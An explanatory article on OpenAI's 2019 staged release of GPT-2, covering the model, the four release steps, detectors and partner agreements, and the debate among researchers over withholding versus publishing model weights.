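# The staged release of GPT-2 in 2019, and why other AI developers copied it and then stopped

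## What GPT-2 was and how it was released in 2019

GPT-2 is a language model, a computer program that generates text. OpenAI, an AI laboratory in San Francisco, announced it on 14 February 2019, having trained it in four sizes. At first OpenAI published only the smallest, because it was concerned that people would use the largest to mass-produce misleading news, spam and abusive posts. It published the second size in May, the third in August and the largest in November, nine months after the announcement. OpenAI came to call this a staged release, meaning that a developer publishes a model in steps and studies the risks between steps. The decision set off a public debate among AI researchers about when a developer should hold back a finished model.

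### The model and its training

A language model assigns a probability to every word that might come next in a text. After "the kettle is", a good model gives "boiling" a high probability and "parliament" a very low one. Radford, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, the technical paper on GPT-2, write the probability of a whole text x as a product, in which each symbol s depends on all the symbols before it:

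p(x) = p(s₁) × p(s₂ | s₁) × … × p(sₙ | s₁, …, sₙ₋₁)

GPT-2 has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, which are words and pieces of words. To generate text, it computes a probability for each possible next token, draws one at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. A user can supply an opening sentence on any subject and get a continuation. GPT-2 uses up to 1,024 tokens of preceding text at a time.

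The model uses numbers called parameters to turn the preceding text into probabilities for the next word. Training adjusts the parameters in many small steps so that the model gives more probability to the words that actually come next in the training texts. The number of parameters is a rough measure of a model's size. Their values after training are called the model's weights, and most of the dispute over GPT-2 was about the file that contains them.

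Radford and colleagues trained GPT-2 on a collection of web pages they called WebText. They wanted pages that people had found worth reading, so they gathered every outside link on Reddit that had earned at least three points ("karma") from other users. That gave them 45 million links. After cleaning and removing duplicates, they had slightly over 8 million documents, or 40 gigabytes of text, with nothing linked after December 2017. They left out Wikipedia because many of the standard tests draw on it. OpenAI's list of the most common sources, reproduced in a Santa Clara University teaching case on the release, begins with Google, Archive, Blogspot, GitHub and the New York Times.

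GPT-2 was a scaled-up version of OpenAI's earlier model GPT, with more than ten times the parameters and training data. Researchers were surprised by how much it could do after training only to predict the next word. Most earlier language models had learned from a single sort of text, such as news or Wikipedia, and developers then trained them again for each task. GPT-2 had no such extra training, yet it beat the previous best results on seven of eight standard language-modelling datasets. One of these, LAMBADA, tests whether a model can predict the last word of a passage that a person can complete only after reading much of the preceding text. Researchers score it by perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely words the model is choosing between. The previous record was 99.8 and GPT-2 scored 8.6, while OpenAI estimated that human readers would score about 1 to 2. On a test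 of questions about a document, GPT-2 matched or beat three of four comparison systems without using the test's roughly 127,000 training examples. It performed much worse than specialised systems on translation and summarisation.

GPT-2 drew public attention for the quality of its prose. MIT Technology Review's *An AI that writes convincing prose risks mass-producing fake news* (2019) opened with a GPT-2 news story in which Russia declares war on the United States after Donald Trump accidentally fires a missile, with official statements from both sides. The AI researcher Melanie Mitchell compared an older text generator, Stu-Bot, to a dripping faucet and GPT-2 to Niagara Falls. OpenAI's announcement, *Better language models and their implications* (2019), made more measured claims. Its samples were hand-picked. About half of the attempts were reasonable on subjects that were common in the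 training text, such as Brexit, but results on technical subjects could be poor, and the model sometimes described fires burning under water. Still, it could stay on topic for a page or more, which was unusual in 2019. OpenAI had also fine-tuned GPT-2, meaning that it had trained the finished model further on a narrower set of texts, in this case Amazon reviews, and could then generate reviews with a chosen star rating.

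### Weights and the range of release options

*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) sets out six levels of access that a developer can give to a finished model, from keeping it secret to publishing it. Irene Solaiman had been first author on OpenAI's report on the GPT-2 release and had since moved to Hugging Face, which distributes AI models. Her examples date from 2018 to 2022.

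| Level | What people outside the developer get | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | Nothing, or only an announcement | DeepMind's language model Gopher |
| Gradual or staged | More of the system at each step | GPT-2 |
| Hosted | A web page or chat program in which to try the model | The image generator Midjourney |
| Cloud-based (API) | An interface through which their own software can query the model, and sometimes fine-tune it | GPT-3 at its first release |
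| Downloadable | The weights, though not necessarily the training data | Meta's OPT-175B |
| Fully open | Weights, data, code and documentation | BLOOM, from the BigScience research community |

Staged release fits this scale a little awkwardly, because it describes a process over time, while the other five categories describe fixed levels of access. Solaiman sorts systems by how their developers first released them, and she notes that GPT-2 might count as downloadable today. But each public stage was a download from the start. In June 2019, anyone could download the weights of the two smaller models, while only a few approved partners had access to the two larger ones.

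The most important distinction is between hosted or API access and downloads. With hosted access, the weights stay on the developer's servers, so the developer can monitor what users ask for, limit how much they generate, cut off anyone who abuses the service, or close it altogether. None of this is possible once the weights are public, because anyone who has the file can copy it, run it in private, fine-tune it for a purpose the developer never intended, and strip out any filters. Deleting the original doesn't remove the copies. Miles Brundage, a policy researcher at OpenAI, said on the day of the announcement, in the 80,000 Hours podcast interview *Askell, Brundage & Clark on whether policy has a hope*, that a trained system is easy to copy and that this affects how to release it.

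Outside researchers learn less about a hosted model because they can test it only through the questions its interface allows. Hosting alone also doesn't keep the weights secure. Stability AI first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion through hosted access in 2022 and planned to publish the weights later, but according to Solaiman, somebody leaked them after 12 days. Even if a developer keeps its weights secure, someone else can replicate the model by training an equivalent one from the published description. OpenAI conceded in February 2019 that some researchers could already do this with GPT-2. It claimed only that withholding the weights would keep the number of people who could do so small at first and give others time to discuss the matter.

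### The four steps

The dates below follow the release timeline in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019), a report that OpenAI published with its partners and updated for the final stage of the release.

| 2019 | Parameters | Figure in the early documents | What came with the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | 117 million | Technical paper; code for generating text |
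| May | 355 million | 345 million | Samples from all four models; part of WebText; a simple detector |
| August | 774 million | 762 million | First version of the report; a model-sharing agreement |
| November | 1.5 billion | 1,542 million | Updated report; a stronger detector |

The two columns of figures refer to the same four models. OpenAI later noted on the GPT-2 code page that the parameter counts in the paper and the first blog posts were wrong "due to an error". Writers who used the February and May documents therefore refer to 117M and 345M models, which later writers call 124M and 355M. The corrected count for the largest model is 1,558 million, which rounds to 1.6 billion, but OpenAI still gave its size as 1.5 billion.

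The name "GPT-2" came to cover all four models, but in the technical paper it means only the largest. Radford and colleagues trained the three smaller models for comparison. The smallest was the same size as the original GPT, and the second smallest was the same size as the largest version of BERT, a language model Google had built the year before. The first two models OpenAI released were therefore no larger than models that already existed, and its caution in the spring of 2019 applied to the two larger ones.

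### Whether OpenAI planned the stages

By November OpenAI was describing the whole sequence of releases as planned. Solaiman and colleagues write that OpenAI chose a staged process and released the smallest model in February as the first step. In its blog post on the final release, OpenAI said it had continued with its "original staged release plan".

OpenAI wrote in its February announcement that it was not releasing the trained model, but was releasing a much smaller one as "an experiment in responsible disclosure". It withheld GPT-2's training data, training code and weights. It gave no dates or conditions for releasing further models, and did not indicate that it would release the two middle sizes. Its only commitment about timing was to discuss the strategy publicly again in six months. Amanda Askell, a colleague of Brundage's, was just as direct in the 80,000 Hours interview, saying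 that OpenAI did not feel comfortable releasing the model and was telling people so.

"Responsible disclosure" is a term from computer security. A researcher who finds a flaw in software tells the maker first and publishes the details later, when the maker has had time to fix it. *The Offense Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, a paper from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, treats the GPT-2 debate as an example of how heavily AI researchers relied on ideas from that field. The term suggests that publication is only delayed. So does an early version of the notes to the GPT-2 code, in which OpenAI wrote that it had released only the smaller version "for now".

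The words "staged release" enter the announcement page with an update of May 2019. OpenAI defined the term there as "the gradual release of a family of models over time" and gave its purpose, which was to let people assess the models, discuss what they meant for society and judge the effects after each stage. It presented the 345M model (as it then called it) as the next step in this strategy, which made February the first step in retrospect. It also listed what it had weighed:

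- how easily different users could get coherent text from each size, and how much human help that took
- how soon other people were likely to replicate the model and publish it
- any evidence of real use or misuse, and demonstrations of what was possible
- the demand for beneficial uses, and the advice of outside experts

OpenAI judged the second model riskier than the first but much less risky than the largest, and thought that many others could already train something like it. It had promised a discussion at the six-month mark, and now expanded that promise to include a fuller analysis of the effects of language models on society, along with the rules of thumb it used for release decisions. This promise led to the August report.

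In August OpenAI wrote that it planned to publish the largest model "in a few months", but that a partner's findings or misuse of the 774M model could change that plan. By November other developers had released larger language models. OpenAI went ahead with the release, saying this was partly to give the community a test case of a complete staged release.

OpenAI most likely began by withholding a model, intending to reconsider later, and decided on the stages some time between February and May. It may have had an unpublished plan from the start, and it had the four models ready to follow one, but no outsider could have known in February that the largest model would be public before the end of the year. Solaiman's 2023 paper defines staged release as release over a predetermined amount of time. GPT-2 is only a partial precedent for that, because the only date OpenAI set in advance was for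 a discussion.

### The detection tools and the partners

The time between releases was useful only if somebody used it to study the models, and people outside OpenAI could not study models they did not have. OpenAI addressed this in two ways.

In May, OpenAI published a dataset of text generated by all four sizes of GPT-2, including the models it was withholding, with about 250,000 samples for each model and setting. Half of the settings restricted the model to its most likely next words at each step, which makes the text more predictable and repetitive, and half did not. OpenAI also released a portion of WebText so that researchers could compare human and synthetic text (text generated by a model) of the same general kind. It gave them a first detector to improve on, a simple statistical classifier that looks at how often words and pairs of neighbouring words occur. In November it released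 a more elaborate detector, built by fine-tuning RoBERTa, a language model that analyses text but does not generate it, to tell GPT-2's passages from those in WebText. OpenAI knew that anyone trying to evade detection could practise against this detector.

OpenAI also began giving a few research groups access to the larger models in May, and by August it had four such partners. Cornell University studied how readily people believe disinformation generated by a language model. A centre on terrorism and extremism at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies studied how extremists could use GPT-2. The University of Oregon examined the model's biases, and the University of Texas at Austin tested whether software can still recognise GPT-2's text after fine-tuning.

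Some partners received the model, some a secure interface for drawing samples from it, and some both. The interface is a form of hosted access, and OpenAI could close it. A partner with the weights was another matter, because a developer has no technical means of stopping a trusted colleague from passing a file on. Solaiman calls such gating of downloads unreliable for this reason, though still a barrier. In place of a technical control OpenAI had a contract, which took long negotiation with the prospective partners. Solaiman and colleagues summarise its terms:

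- The partner could use the model only for approved purposes, which an annex spelled out for each partner. It could not pass the model to third parties, use it commercially or publish derivative works without permission.
- It had to update OpenAI on its research every four weeks and deliver a written report at the end.
- It had to send OpenAI any manuscript 30 days before submitting it to a publisher, and could not publish without OpenAI's written approval. OpenAI could refuse only on safety grounds.
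- OpenAI's liability was narrowly limited, and the partner's was unlimited.
- The agreement lapsed at the end of the evaluation period, and either side could leave earlier with 30 days' notice.

OpenAI published a generic version of the partnership agreement in August for other organisations to use. Its weakness as a template is that OpenAI could review the partners' results before publication and block them on safety grounds, even though those results were meant to show how dangerous the model was and inform OpenAI's decision to publish it. OpenAI could not block a finding merely because it was embarrassing. But the summary of the agreement provides for no outside arbiter, and many findings about a model withheld on safety grounds could themselves be considered safety risks.

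## The case for holding the model back

OpenAI's policy team and its supporters gave three reasons for withholding the largest GPT-2. First, delay would give others time to prepare for machine-written text. Second, releasing the smaller models first would teach OpenAI something about the larger ones before it irreversibly released them. Third, the staged release would be practice for handling later models that might do serious harm. The first two reasons apply only if GPT-2 might have been dangerous, but the third applies even if it was harmless, since developers can practise on a harmless model.

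Holding back a harmless model is a less serious mistake than releasing a harmful one, because a developer can publish a model later but cannot recall its weights once they are out. The delay means that other people lose some months of research and useful applications. In February 2019 OpenAI did not know whether releasing GPT-2 would be harmful, and it wrote in the announcement that it was "not sure that it is the right decision today" to hold the model back.

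### The misuse they feared

People have always been able to write false stories and fake reviews, but they had to do the writing themselves or pay someone else to do it. OpenAI's main argument was that GPT-2, together with recent programs for faking images, audio and video, was making disinformation campaigns cheaper. Solaiman and colleagues later admitted that OpenAI had been unsure at the time how best to describe this risk.

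Eric Zelikman, a Stanford student, made the case for withholding the model in The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model* (2019), a reply to an open letter that had urged OpenAI to publish it. His main example was astroturfing, or faking grassroots support for a cause. Someone had flooded the US Federal Communications Commission with fake comments in favour of dropping its net neutrality rules, but they were easy to spot because nearly all followed the same template. Human writers can vary their comments, but they are slow and expensive. Zelikman thought GPT-2 would let one person produce any number of short, varied and realistic comments on any article, and so make a fringe opinion look like a consensus.

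GPT-2 could be misused even though its longer texts tended to become incoherent. A two-sentence comment is too short for this to be much of a problem, and in Zelikman's view fake news didn't need to be consistent either, since most of it only had to repeat its headline.

Others replied that the public had learned to distrust photographs after Photoshop and would learn to distrust text in the same way. Zelikman considered three ways people might adapt. Websites could check every user's identity, but by his figures only about 0.1% of Twitter accounts were verified, and forums such as Reddit depend on anonymity. People could listen only to those they already trusted, but this would reinforce echo chambers and make open forums pointless. Or they could write at greater length than a model could manage, but this would work only until models improved. He concluded that people could adapt to synthetic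 text, but only by giving up things they valued about the internet.

### Time to prepare

Solaiman and colleagues hoped that the nine months of staged release gave researchers time to work on defences and the public time to get used to mistrusting what it reads "a little more". Zelikman said lawmakers could use the time too. OpenAI had also suggested in February that governments monitor the spread of AI more systematically and that politicians consider penalties for misusing such systems.

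Delay helps only if somebody uses the time to build defences and nobody else publishes an equivalent model in the meantime. OpenAI had little control over either condition and was open about the second. Before the announcement, according to Solaiman and colleagues, it did not know whether other laboratories would develop and publish similar systems, or how quickly. It had trouble finding out because researchers usually keep unpublished work private. By August OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, though none had released a model as large as the one it was withholding.

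In November, Solaiman and colleagues at OpenAI went further, writing that "security through obscurity", or protecting a system by keeping its workings secret, was no longer a valid release strategy. OpenAI had already described the model and published smaller versions, so anyone motivated enough could replicate the full model. In the first weeks of the debate, Zelikman had expected a copy to appear online within a few months. He also saw that the governments and large corporations with the most to gain from a propaganda machine were also best able to build their own.

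What remains is a narrower argument about who gets the model, and when. Solaiman and colleagues sorted possible attackers into three tiers:

- people with little skill and few resources, who may be ideologically motivated or merely curious
- programmers able and willing to build a malicious product, such as a tool for web spam
- highly skilled and well-funded groups with long-term aims, such as those that states sponsor

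They concluded that staged release mainly affects the low and middle tiers, who could run a downloaded model but would struggle to train one. Withholding the model therefore keeps it from them for a time. But by November OpenAI had also concluded that the lower tiers, the people the delay hindered most, were a less immediate threat than it had thought.

Zelikman preferred a flat refusal to publish over a temporary delay, because he thought it would put more pressure on lawmakers and AI researchers to deal with the problem. He wrote that he would have supported a delay of a fixed number of months if he had believed they would deal with it in that time. He made an exception for non-profit institutions that wanted the model for specific research under contract, an arrangement close to the partnerships OpenAI set up in May.

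### Evidence from the smaller models

Releasing the models in order of size makes sense if a larger model does the same things as a smaller one, only better. Solaiman and colleagues reasoned that qualities such as coherence tend to improve with size, so findings about a small model can guide decisions about a bigger one. Their detection tests fit this pattern. The simple detector from May distinguished the smallest model's unrestricted output from human text with 88% accuracy, and the largest model's with 74%, where guessing would give 50%.

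However, OpenAI could learn this without publishing anything, because it had all four models and could test them in private. A public release could also show what strangers would do with the model. OpenAI later reported in *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) that deploying its models had taught it far more about misuse than research alone could have, and that the misuse often took different forms from those it had feared most.

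That experience came from hosted models, though, and OpenAI could not monitor downloads of GPT-2 in the same way. It watched forums where people had previously organised disinformation and hate campaigns. This could reveal talk about GPT-2 and perhaps some shared code, but not what a competent group was doing on its own computers. Solaiman and colleagues acknowledged that state-level groups in particular were hard to observe. A few months without visible misuse after the release of a small model were some evidence that amateurs were not misusing it, but very little evidence about anyone else.

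OpenAI reported in November that readers in Cornell's survey had found the largest model's text only marginally more credible than the third model's, and said this made it more inclined to release the largest. Cornell could compare the two because, as a partner, it had access to the withheld model. Vetted access therefore provided some of the evidence that the public stages were meant to produce.

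A staged release also protects people only if the developer is willing to stop between stages. Nothing in 2019 made OpenAI stop, so the episode doesn't show how much evidence of harm it would have taken.

### Practice for later models

The argument that withholding GPT-2 was useful practice for later cases does not depend on the model being dangerous. In the February announcement, OpenAI quoted its 2018 charter, in which it had predicted that safety and security concerns would lead it to publish less in future. It noted that biologists and computer-security researchers had long debated when to publish work that others could misuse, and it hoped GPT-2 would be a case study for a similar debate in AI. Zelikman called GPT-2 a "good toy example" and argued that researchers should build up expectations on cases of low consequence before they face the hard ones.

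The best evidence that OpenAI meant this is that it completed the staged release in November 2019, even though larger models were already public and finishing offered little further protection. It did so as a test case that it hoped would be useful to the developers of "future powerful models".

Some observers who doubted the rest of the case accepted this part. Chip Huyen, an engineer at the chip maker Nvidia, told MIT Technology Review that staged release had not been particularly useful for GPT-2, because others could replicate the work so easily, but that it might set a precedent for later projects. *How to Share Dangerous AI*, from the education company deeplearning.ai, noted in an unsigned editorial comment that two Brown University students with no background in language modelling had already replicated GPT-2. It still said that AI needed some sort of gatekeeping and that staged release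 might be the right method.

The argument that delaying GPT-2 was useful practice would hold even if the model were harmless, but it depends on three conditions. Later models have to be dangerous enough to need the habit of delaying release, the habit has to survive until they arrive, and, most importantly, other developers have to copy it. A laboratory that delays its models while its rivals publish equivalent ones protects nobody. In his Oxford dissertation, which takes the GPT-2 release as a case study, Shevlane describes open sharing as routine and expected among AI researchers, so OpenAI was asking them to change a custom.

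Askell and Brundage examined when companies would cooperate in this way, in a paper on responsible AI development that Askell led. According to the summary in Weights & Biases' *An Interview With Miles Brundage From OpenAI*, they treated it as a collective action problem, in which everyone may be better off if all take care but each is tempted to let the others bear the cost. Suppose a company believes with probability p that its rival will develop AI responsibly. Write a for what the company gains if both do so, b if it does so alone, c if only the rival does, and d if neither does. Responsible development is then the rational choice when

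p × a + (1 − p) × b > p × c + (1 − p) × d

The left side is the company's expected payoff from taking care, and the right side is its expected payoff from cutting corners. Raising p, a or b, or lowering c or d, makes care more likely if the other variables stay the same. Holding back publicly could raise p, because rivals who see a company do this have some reason to expect it to do so again.

GPT-2 was an easy place to start, since OpenAI was not selling it and lost little by waiting. This also limits what rivals could learn from the delay. A company that holds back a research model for nine months has not shown that it would hold back a product worth billions, and rivals would need to know that before risking their own. Companies could also become more confident in each other's restraint by talking, but OpenAI found this difficult because it meant speaking candidly about proprietary systems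 and it was often unclear whom to approach. It still concluded in August that coordination was "difficult, but possible", and cited two other teams that had adopted a similar approach.

### The 2025 dispute over what the episode meant

Jack Clark, who co-wrote the February announcement, looked back on it in 2024, after he had moved to Anthropic, another AI laboratory. *GPT-2 five years later* (Willison, 2024) quotes his comparison with financial trading, where a person can have the right idea about what will happen but is still unlikely to time it correctly. Willison added that anyone could by then train a model of GPT-2's class from scratch for around $20. Clark still stood by the announcement's call for governments to monitor the spread and capabilities of AI.

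OpenAI gave a less sympathetic account in March 2025, in *How we think about safety and alignment*. It wrote that it used to expect artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do any mental task as well as a person, to arrive in a sudden jump. Developers who expect a jump can only practise for it, by treating present systems with "outsized caution relative to their apparent power". OpenAI said it had taken this approach with GPT-2. It had since come to expect gradual progress and had adopted what it calls iterative deployment, which means releasing each system and learning from its use how to make the next one safe.

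Miles Brundage objected publicly within days. He had left OpenAI the previous October after more than six years, and Fortune (2024) reported that he complained the company had increasingly restricted what he could publish. *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history* (Nolan, 2025) carries his reply at length. He wrote that the GPT-2 release was "100% consistent" with iterative deployment and foreshadowed it. He said OpenAI had released the model incrementally and shared lessons at each step, and that many security experts had thanked it for its caution. He also said that none of this rested on a belief that AGI would come in a jump. TechCrunch, in *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead criticizes the company for ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history* (2025), also reported that he conceded immediate publication would probably have been fine. He did not think this made immediate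 publication the responsible choice given what OpenAI knew in 2019.

The 2019 documents support Brundage about the motive. OpenAI's stated concerns were fake news, impersonation, abuse and spam, none of which requires a jump to AGI. OpenAI said in 2025 that it had also wanted to practise for more powerful models, but it expected the problems to "grow, rather than diminish, over time", and practice is at least as useful when progress is gradual. Brundage's "100% consistent" is too strong, though, because OpenAI announced no sequence of stages in February and could not withdraw any of the models it published.

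Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, overlooks this last point in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy* (2025). He defends the GPT-2 release as a way to test whether a model is harmless while the developer can still turn it off, but OpenAI could only have cancelled the next stage. He also quotes a different version of OpenAI's passage, in which OpenAI calls the caution "disproportionate" and says it "didn't release" GPT-2. OpenAI now says on its site that it "initially" didn't release the model. If Mowshowitz copied the passage correctly, OpenAI reworded it and, by adding "initially", conceded part of Brundage's complaint.

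Brundage cared less about the history than about the lesson OpenAI might draw from it. Nolan quotes his fear that OpenAI was setting up a burden of proof under which it would keep releasing models unless someone had overwhelming evidence of imminent danger. Robert Trager, who co-directs the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, told her that iterative deployment works best when a developer releases models often and changes little between them, and that OpenAI's next systems might differ too much from its last. Mowshowitz supports iterative deployment for current models, but only if developers use it partly to decide when to stop.

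## The case for releasing it at once

Many AI researchers thought OpenAI had no good reason to break with their custom of publishing models. Some objected to the withholding itself, arguing that capable adversaries could rebuild the model anyway, that defenders needed it to prepare, and that outside scientists could not check OpenAI's claims without it. Others objected to the announcement, because OpenAI had shown the model to journalists before researchers and had raised what they considered a false alarm. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, recalled in a review of the year that many machine-learning researchers saw the decision as a deliberate attempt to create hype, while people working on AI policy mostly welcomed it, even if this particular model was not especially risky.

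Jeremy Howard, a founder of the AI company fast.ai, wrote one of the first careful arguments for release, although he was not sure he agreed with it. He had helped develop some of the methods behind models like GPT-2 and had been warning about their misuse. His post, *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (Howard, 2019), appeared on 15 February, the day after the announcement. He had read many attacks on the decision, but none engaged with what OpenAI's researchers had written, so he tried to write one that did.

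### The cost of rebuilding GPT-2

OpenAI had not said what GPT-2 cost to train, so Howard estimated it. The original GPT had taken a month on eight GPUs, the graphics chips on which developers train most AI models. GPT-2 had about ten times as many parameters, so he assumed 80 GPUs for a month. Amazon rented out a server with eight GPUs for $7.34 an hour, or about $5,300 a month, so ten servers would cost about $50,000. He doubled this to about $100,000 to allow for trial and error. Someone willing to wait ten months could instead buy eight GPUs and a machine to hold them for about $20,000.

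A price of $100,000 keeps out students and small companies but not governments. Howard thought the most likely abuser was a foreign power that already ran disinformation campaigns and would pay to expand them.

Anima Anandkumar, a Caltech professor who also directed machine-learning research at Nvidia, made the same objection more angrily. She called the decision "Malicious BS" on Twitter (Vincent 2019, *AI researchers debate ethics of sharing*, The Verge) and wrote in a blog post that OpenAI was using its clout to make research "more closed and inaccessible". In a panel discussion, she said the decision most hurt students and academics in marginalised communities, because they had the fewest resources, and did little to stop malicious groups from copying the model (*Experts say OpenAI's controversial model is a potential threat to society*, VentureBeat). She told Vincent that automated spam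 and misinformation were a real threat but that limiting access to this one model would not solve the problem.

Zachary Lipton, who ran the machine-learning blog Approximately Correct, asked what OpenAI achieved by withholding a model that others would soon match. In *OpenAI Trains Language Model, Mass Hysteria Ensues* (Lipton, 2019), he called GPT-2 good but ordinary work, the sort of advance he would expect from any of dozens of laboratories within a month or two. He thought machine-written text could do harm, and in 2015 he had trained a model to fake product reviews in the style of particular reviewers. A reader pointed out that OpenAI had already conceded that others could copy GPT-2 and was only trying to gain time. Lipton replied that an attempt to address the problem was not necessarily a convincing one.

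The critics were right that others could rebuild the model. In November OpenAI acknowledged that "motivated actors can replicate language models without model release", as quoted in Sophos' *AI wordsmith too dangerous to be released has been released* (2019). But the delay held back spammers and trolls who could run a downloaded model but not train one, as well as honest researchers. Sam Bowman, a professor at New York University, told Axios, in *Keeping AI away from the bad guys* (2019), that the decision felt like a "worst-of-both-worlds compromise" which slowed researchers down and had no real long-term effect on safety. But OpenAI had promised only that the delay would provide more time.

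OpenAI did not dispute that withholding the model hindered researchers. Miles Brundage told Vincent that OpenAI was "acutely aware" of the trade-off and might invite more people to test the model. Nick Cammarata, another OpenAI researcher, supported the decision but said it made him sad to think of the tinkerers who could have built applications or companies on GPT-2. The Gradient quoted him in Eric Zelikman's defence of the decision. A later article in Lawfare, which covers law and national security, credited OpenAI with reducing the disadvantage to smaller institutions by sharing the model with trusted partners. That seems generous, since OpenAI had only four such partners by August, and students without an agreement still had only the smaller models.

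### What defenders needed

Howard then asked how people could resist a disinformation campaign run with a model like GPT-2. He thought the only practical defence was to use the same tools, both to identify false material and to argue against it. He also thought this would work best if many of the people affected had those tools, as with Wikipedia and open-source software, where large groups have proved better at building things than at destroying them. People who had never used a model would also have trouble judging what it could and could not do. Rowan Zellers made a similar argument later in 2019 for sharing his own fake-news generator, Grover.

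Security researchers at the company Endgame, who had co-written a 2018 report on malicious uses of AI with OpenAI and others, had some experience of this choice. In Elastic's *Why we release our security research*, they said they had a history of publishing models, data and code that attackers could conceivably use. They did not think everything should be public, and they wanted a debate about the likely effects before each release.

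OpenAI responded by giving defenders substitutes for the full model, which were the smaller versions, sample texts, and access for a few partners. Samples are enough to train a program that detects GPT-2's ordinary output. They are much less useful for studying what an attacker could do by fine-tuning the model, because a defender has to fine-tune it too. OpenAI's partner at the University of Texas could do this with the larger models, but most other researchers could do it only with the sizes OpenAI had published. Shevlane interviewed 42 members of the AI research community for *The Artefacts of Intelligence*. He concludes that when limiting the spread of GPT-2 conflicted with giving researchers access, OpenAI chose to limit its spread. Many researchers objected because they thought they were well placed to study the model's risks.

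Hugh Zhang, a Stanford researcher and an editor at The Gradient, argued that releasing the model would help protect the public by making people aware of what it could do. He made this case in *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model* (2019), the open letter in The Gradient to which Zelikman replied. Zhang divided dangerous technology into destructive kinds, such as chemical weapons, and deceptive kinds, such as faked photographs. Knowing about a bomb does not protect anyone from it, but a deception loses most of its power once people know it is possible. Stalin could have his enemies erased from photographs because few people then knew that photographs could be altered. Photoshop later let schoolchildren do the same, but it did little harm to society because everyone knew about it. Zhang expected people to become just as sceptical of machine-written text.

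Zelikman answered that people mainly use photographs to reinforce what they say in words, so they can distrust photographs without losing their main way of communicating. They would lose much more by distrusting written text. Zhang's argument also has a gap, because people can learn that a technology exists without being able to download it. He thought only specialists read OpenAI's blog, and that a public model would inspire websites and artworks that reached everyone else. But newspapers around the world covered GPT-2 because OpenAI refused to publish the full model.

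### Checking OpenAI's claims

Shevlane writes that "the best description of the model is the model itself". A paper on a language model contains scores and some sample text, but other researchers need to run the model to confirm the scores and see how typical the samples are.

Zhang's essay shows how hard it was to judge GPT-2 from outside. OpenAI's best-known sample was a news story about English-speaking unicorns in the Andes. Zhang noticed that the animals had a single distinctive horn in one sentence and four horns in the next, and he suspected that OpenAI had chosen an absurd opening so that nonsense would fit in. The unselected samples he looked at next seemed to confirm that the published story was unusually good. Alec Radford, the first author of the technical paper, then told Zhang that the essay linked to the wrong page of samples. Zhang added a correction saying that the right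 ones were much closer to the selected stories.

Zhang said OpenAI's reputation put its results beyond question, but that OpenAI had earned that reputation by publishing earlier work that others could check. A less honest laboratory could cite safety to keep others from checking false results. He also complained that OpenAI had not compared GPT-2 with existing models thoroughly enough to show that it was better.

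OpenAI had a partial answer. Anyone could test the smallest model from the first day and see whether it performed as the paper reported, which gave some evidence about the larger ones. Outsiders also had to take the largest model's scores on trust for only nine months.

The critics also worried that other laboratories would become more secretive. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), which campaigns for civil liberties online, pointed out that companies already had commercial reasons to keep their data and code to themselves. The custom of open publication encouraged them to share, and EFF feared that OpenAI's decision would make secrecy respectable. It contrasted GPT-2 with Google's BERT, which researchers had been building on since Google published it a few months earlier. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a small organisation that studies the risks of advanced AI, had already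 announced in November 2018 that it would no longer publish its research by default. But OpenAI was far more prominent, and other laboratories were more likely to follow it.

This objection has outlasted the dispute over GPT-2. Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues argue in *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) that today's closed models are generally unsuitable for scientific work, with some notable exceptions, because developers restrict information about how they build and run them. Yoav Artzi, an academic who depends on open models, calls them a "lifeline for academic research" in *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions* (2026).

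### Journalists before researchers

OpenAI let some reporters try the full model before the announcement under an embargo, so their stories appeared together on 14 February. Matt Gardner, a researcher in the field, complained on Twitter that journalists had seen the large model but no researchers he knew of had. *Who's afraid of OpenAI's big bad text generator*, in The Next Web, reproduced his post, which ended with "Yes, they intentionally blew it up." François Chollet, who created the widely used AI programming library Keras, was among those who called the whole thing a publicity stunt.

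Lipton found it plausible that OpenAI's staff had read the model's fake articles and become genuinely worried. But he also thought OpenAI had a habit of using its blog to win press coverage for immature work, especially by playing up safety. His example was a New York Times story about OpenAI's finding that a system trained towards the wrong objective will behave in ways its designers don't like. He considered that finding obvious.

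Vincent put these complaints to Brundage, who said OpenAI had told reporters that the model sometimes broke down and had hoped they would find the failures themselves. He said they did, but "perhaps not to the same extent we imagined". Delip Rao, who had worked on detecting fake news, replied that OpenAI had supplied the story and the embargo had made the distortion worse. The Next Web considered the embargo ordinary practice and blamed OpenAI's email to journalists. Half of the email was about GPT-2 and half was about the ethics of releasing AI models in general, and reporters combined the two into a story about a machine too dangerous to release.

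The order of access shows that OpenAI wanted attention, and it had said it wanted to start a public discussion. This does not show that its concern was insincere. But letting reporters in first is hard to defend even given OpenAI's own aims. A reporter who tries a few prompts in an afternoon is poorly placed to assess the risk of a language model, and OpenAI could have invited some academics under the same embargo without publishing anything. EFF took no position on whether OpenAI was right to withhold the model, but suggested that it could at least have brought journalists together with outside experts. By the following week, Howard was telling Axios that OpenAI "did the right thing here", even if it had communicated the decision "sub-optimally".

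### The cost of a false alarm

If a laboratory warns that a model may be dangerous and nothing happens, people have less reason to listen the next time. In February, critics mostly complained that OpenAI had not justified its warning. EFF said OpenAI had listed general risks without anything resembling a rigorous assessment, and that hinting at dangers without detailed analysis was itself risky. Rao gave two reasons to think the danger was exaggerated. Much fake news consists of pieces copied from other stories, so the quality of the prose rarely holds its makers back. Spam filters also look beyond the text to signals such as the sender's internet address and recent activity. Yann LeCun, Facebook's head of AI research, jokingly asked whether people should stop having babies, since new humans could also spread fake news.

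Brundage replied that readers should distinguish what OpenAI had said from what others said about it. OpenAI was concerned about increasingly capable text generators in general. He conceded to Vincent that OpenAI "should have been more precise" about which risks came from GPT-2 and which from later systems.

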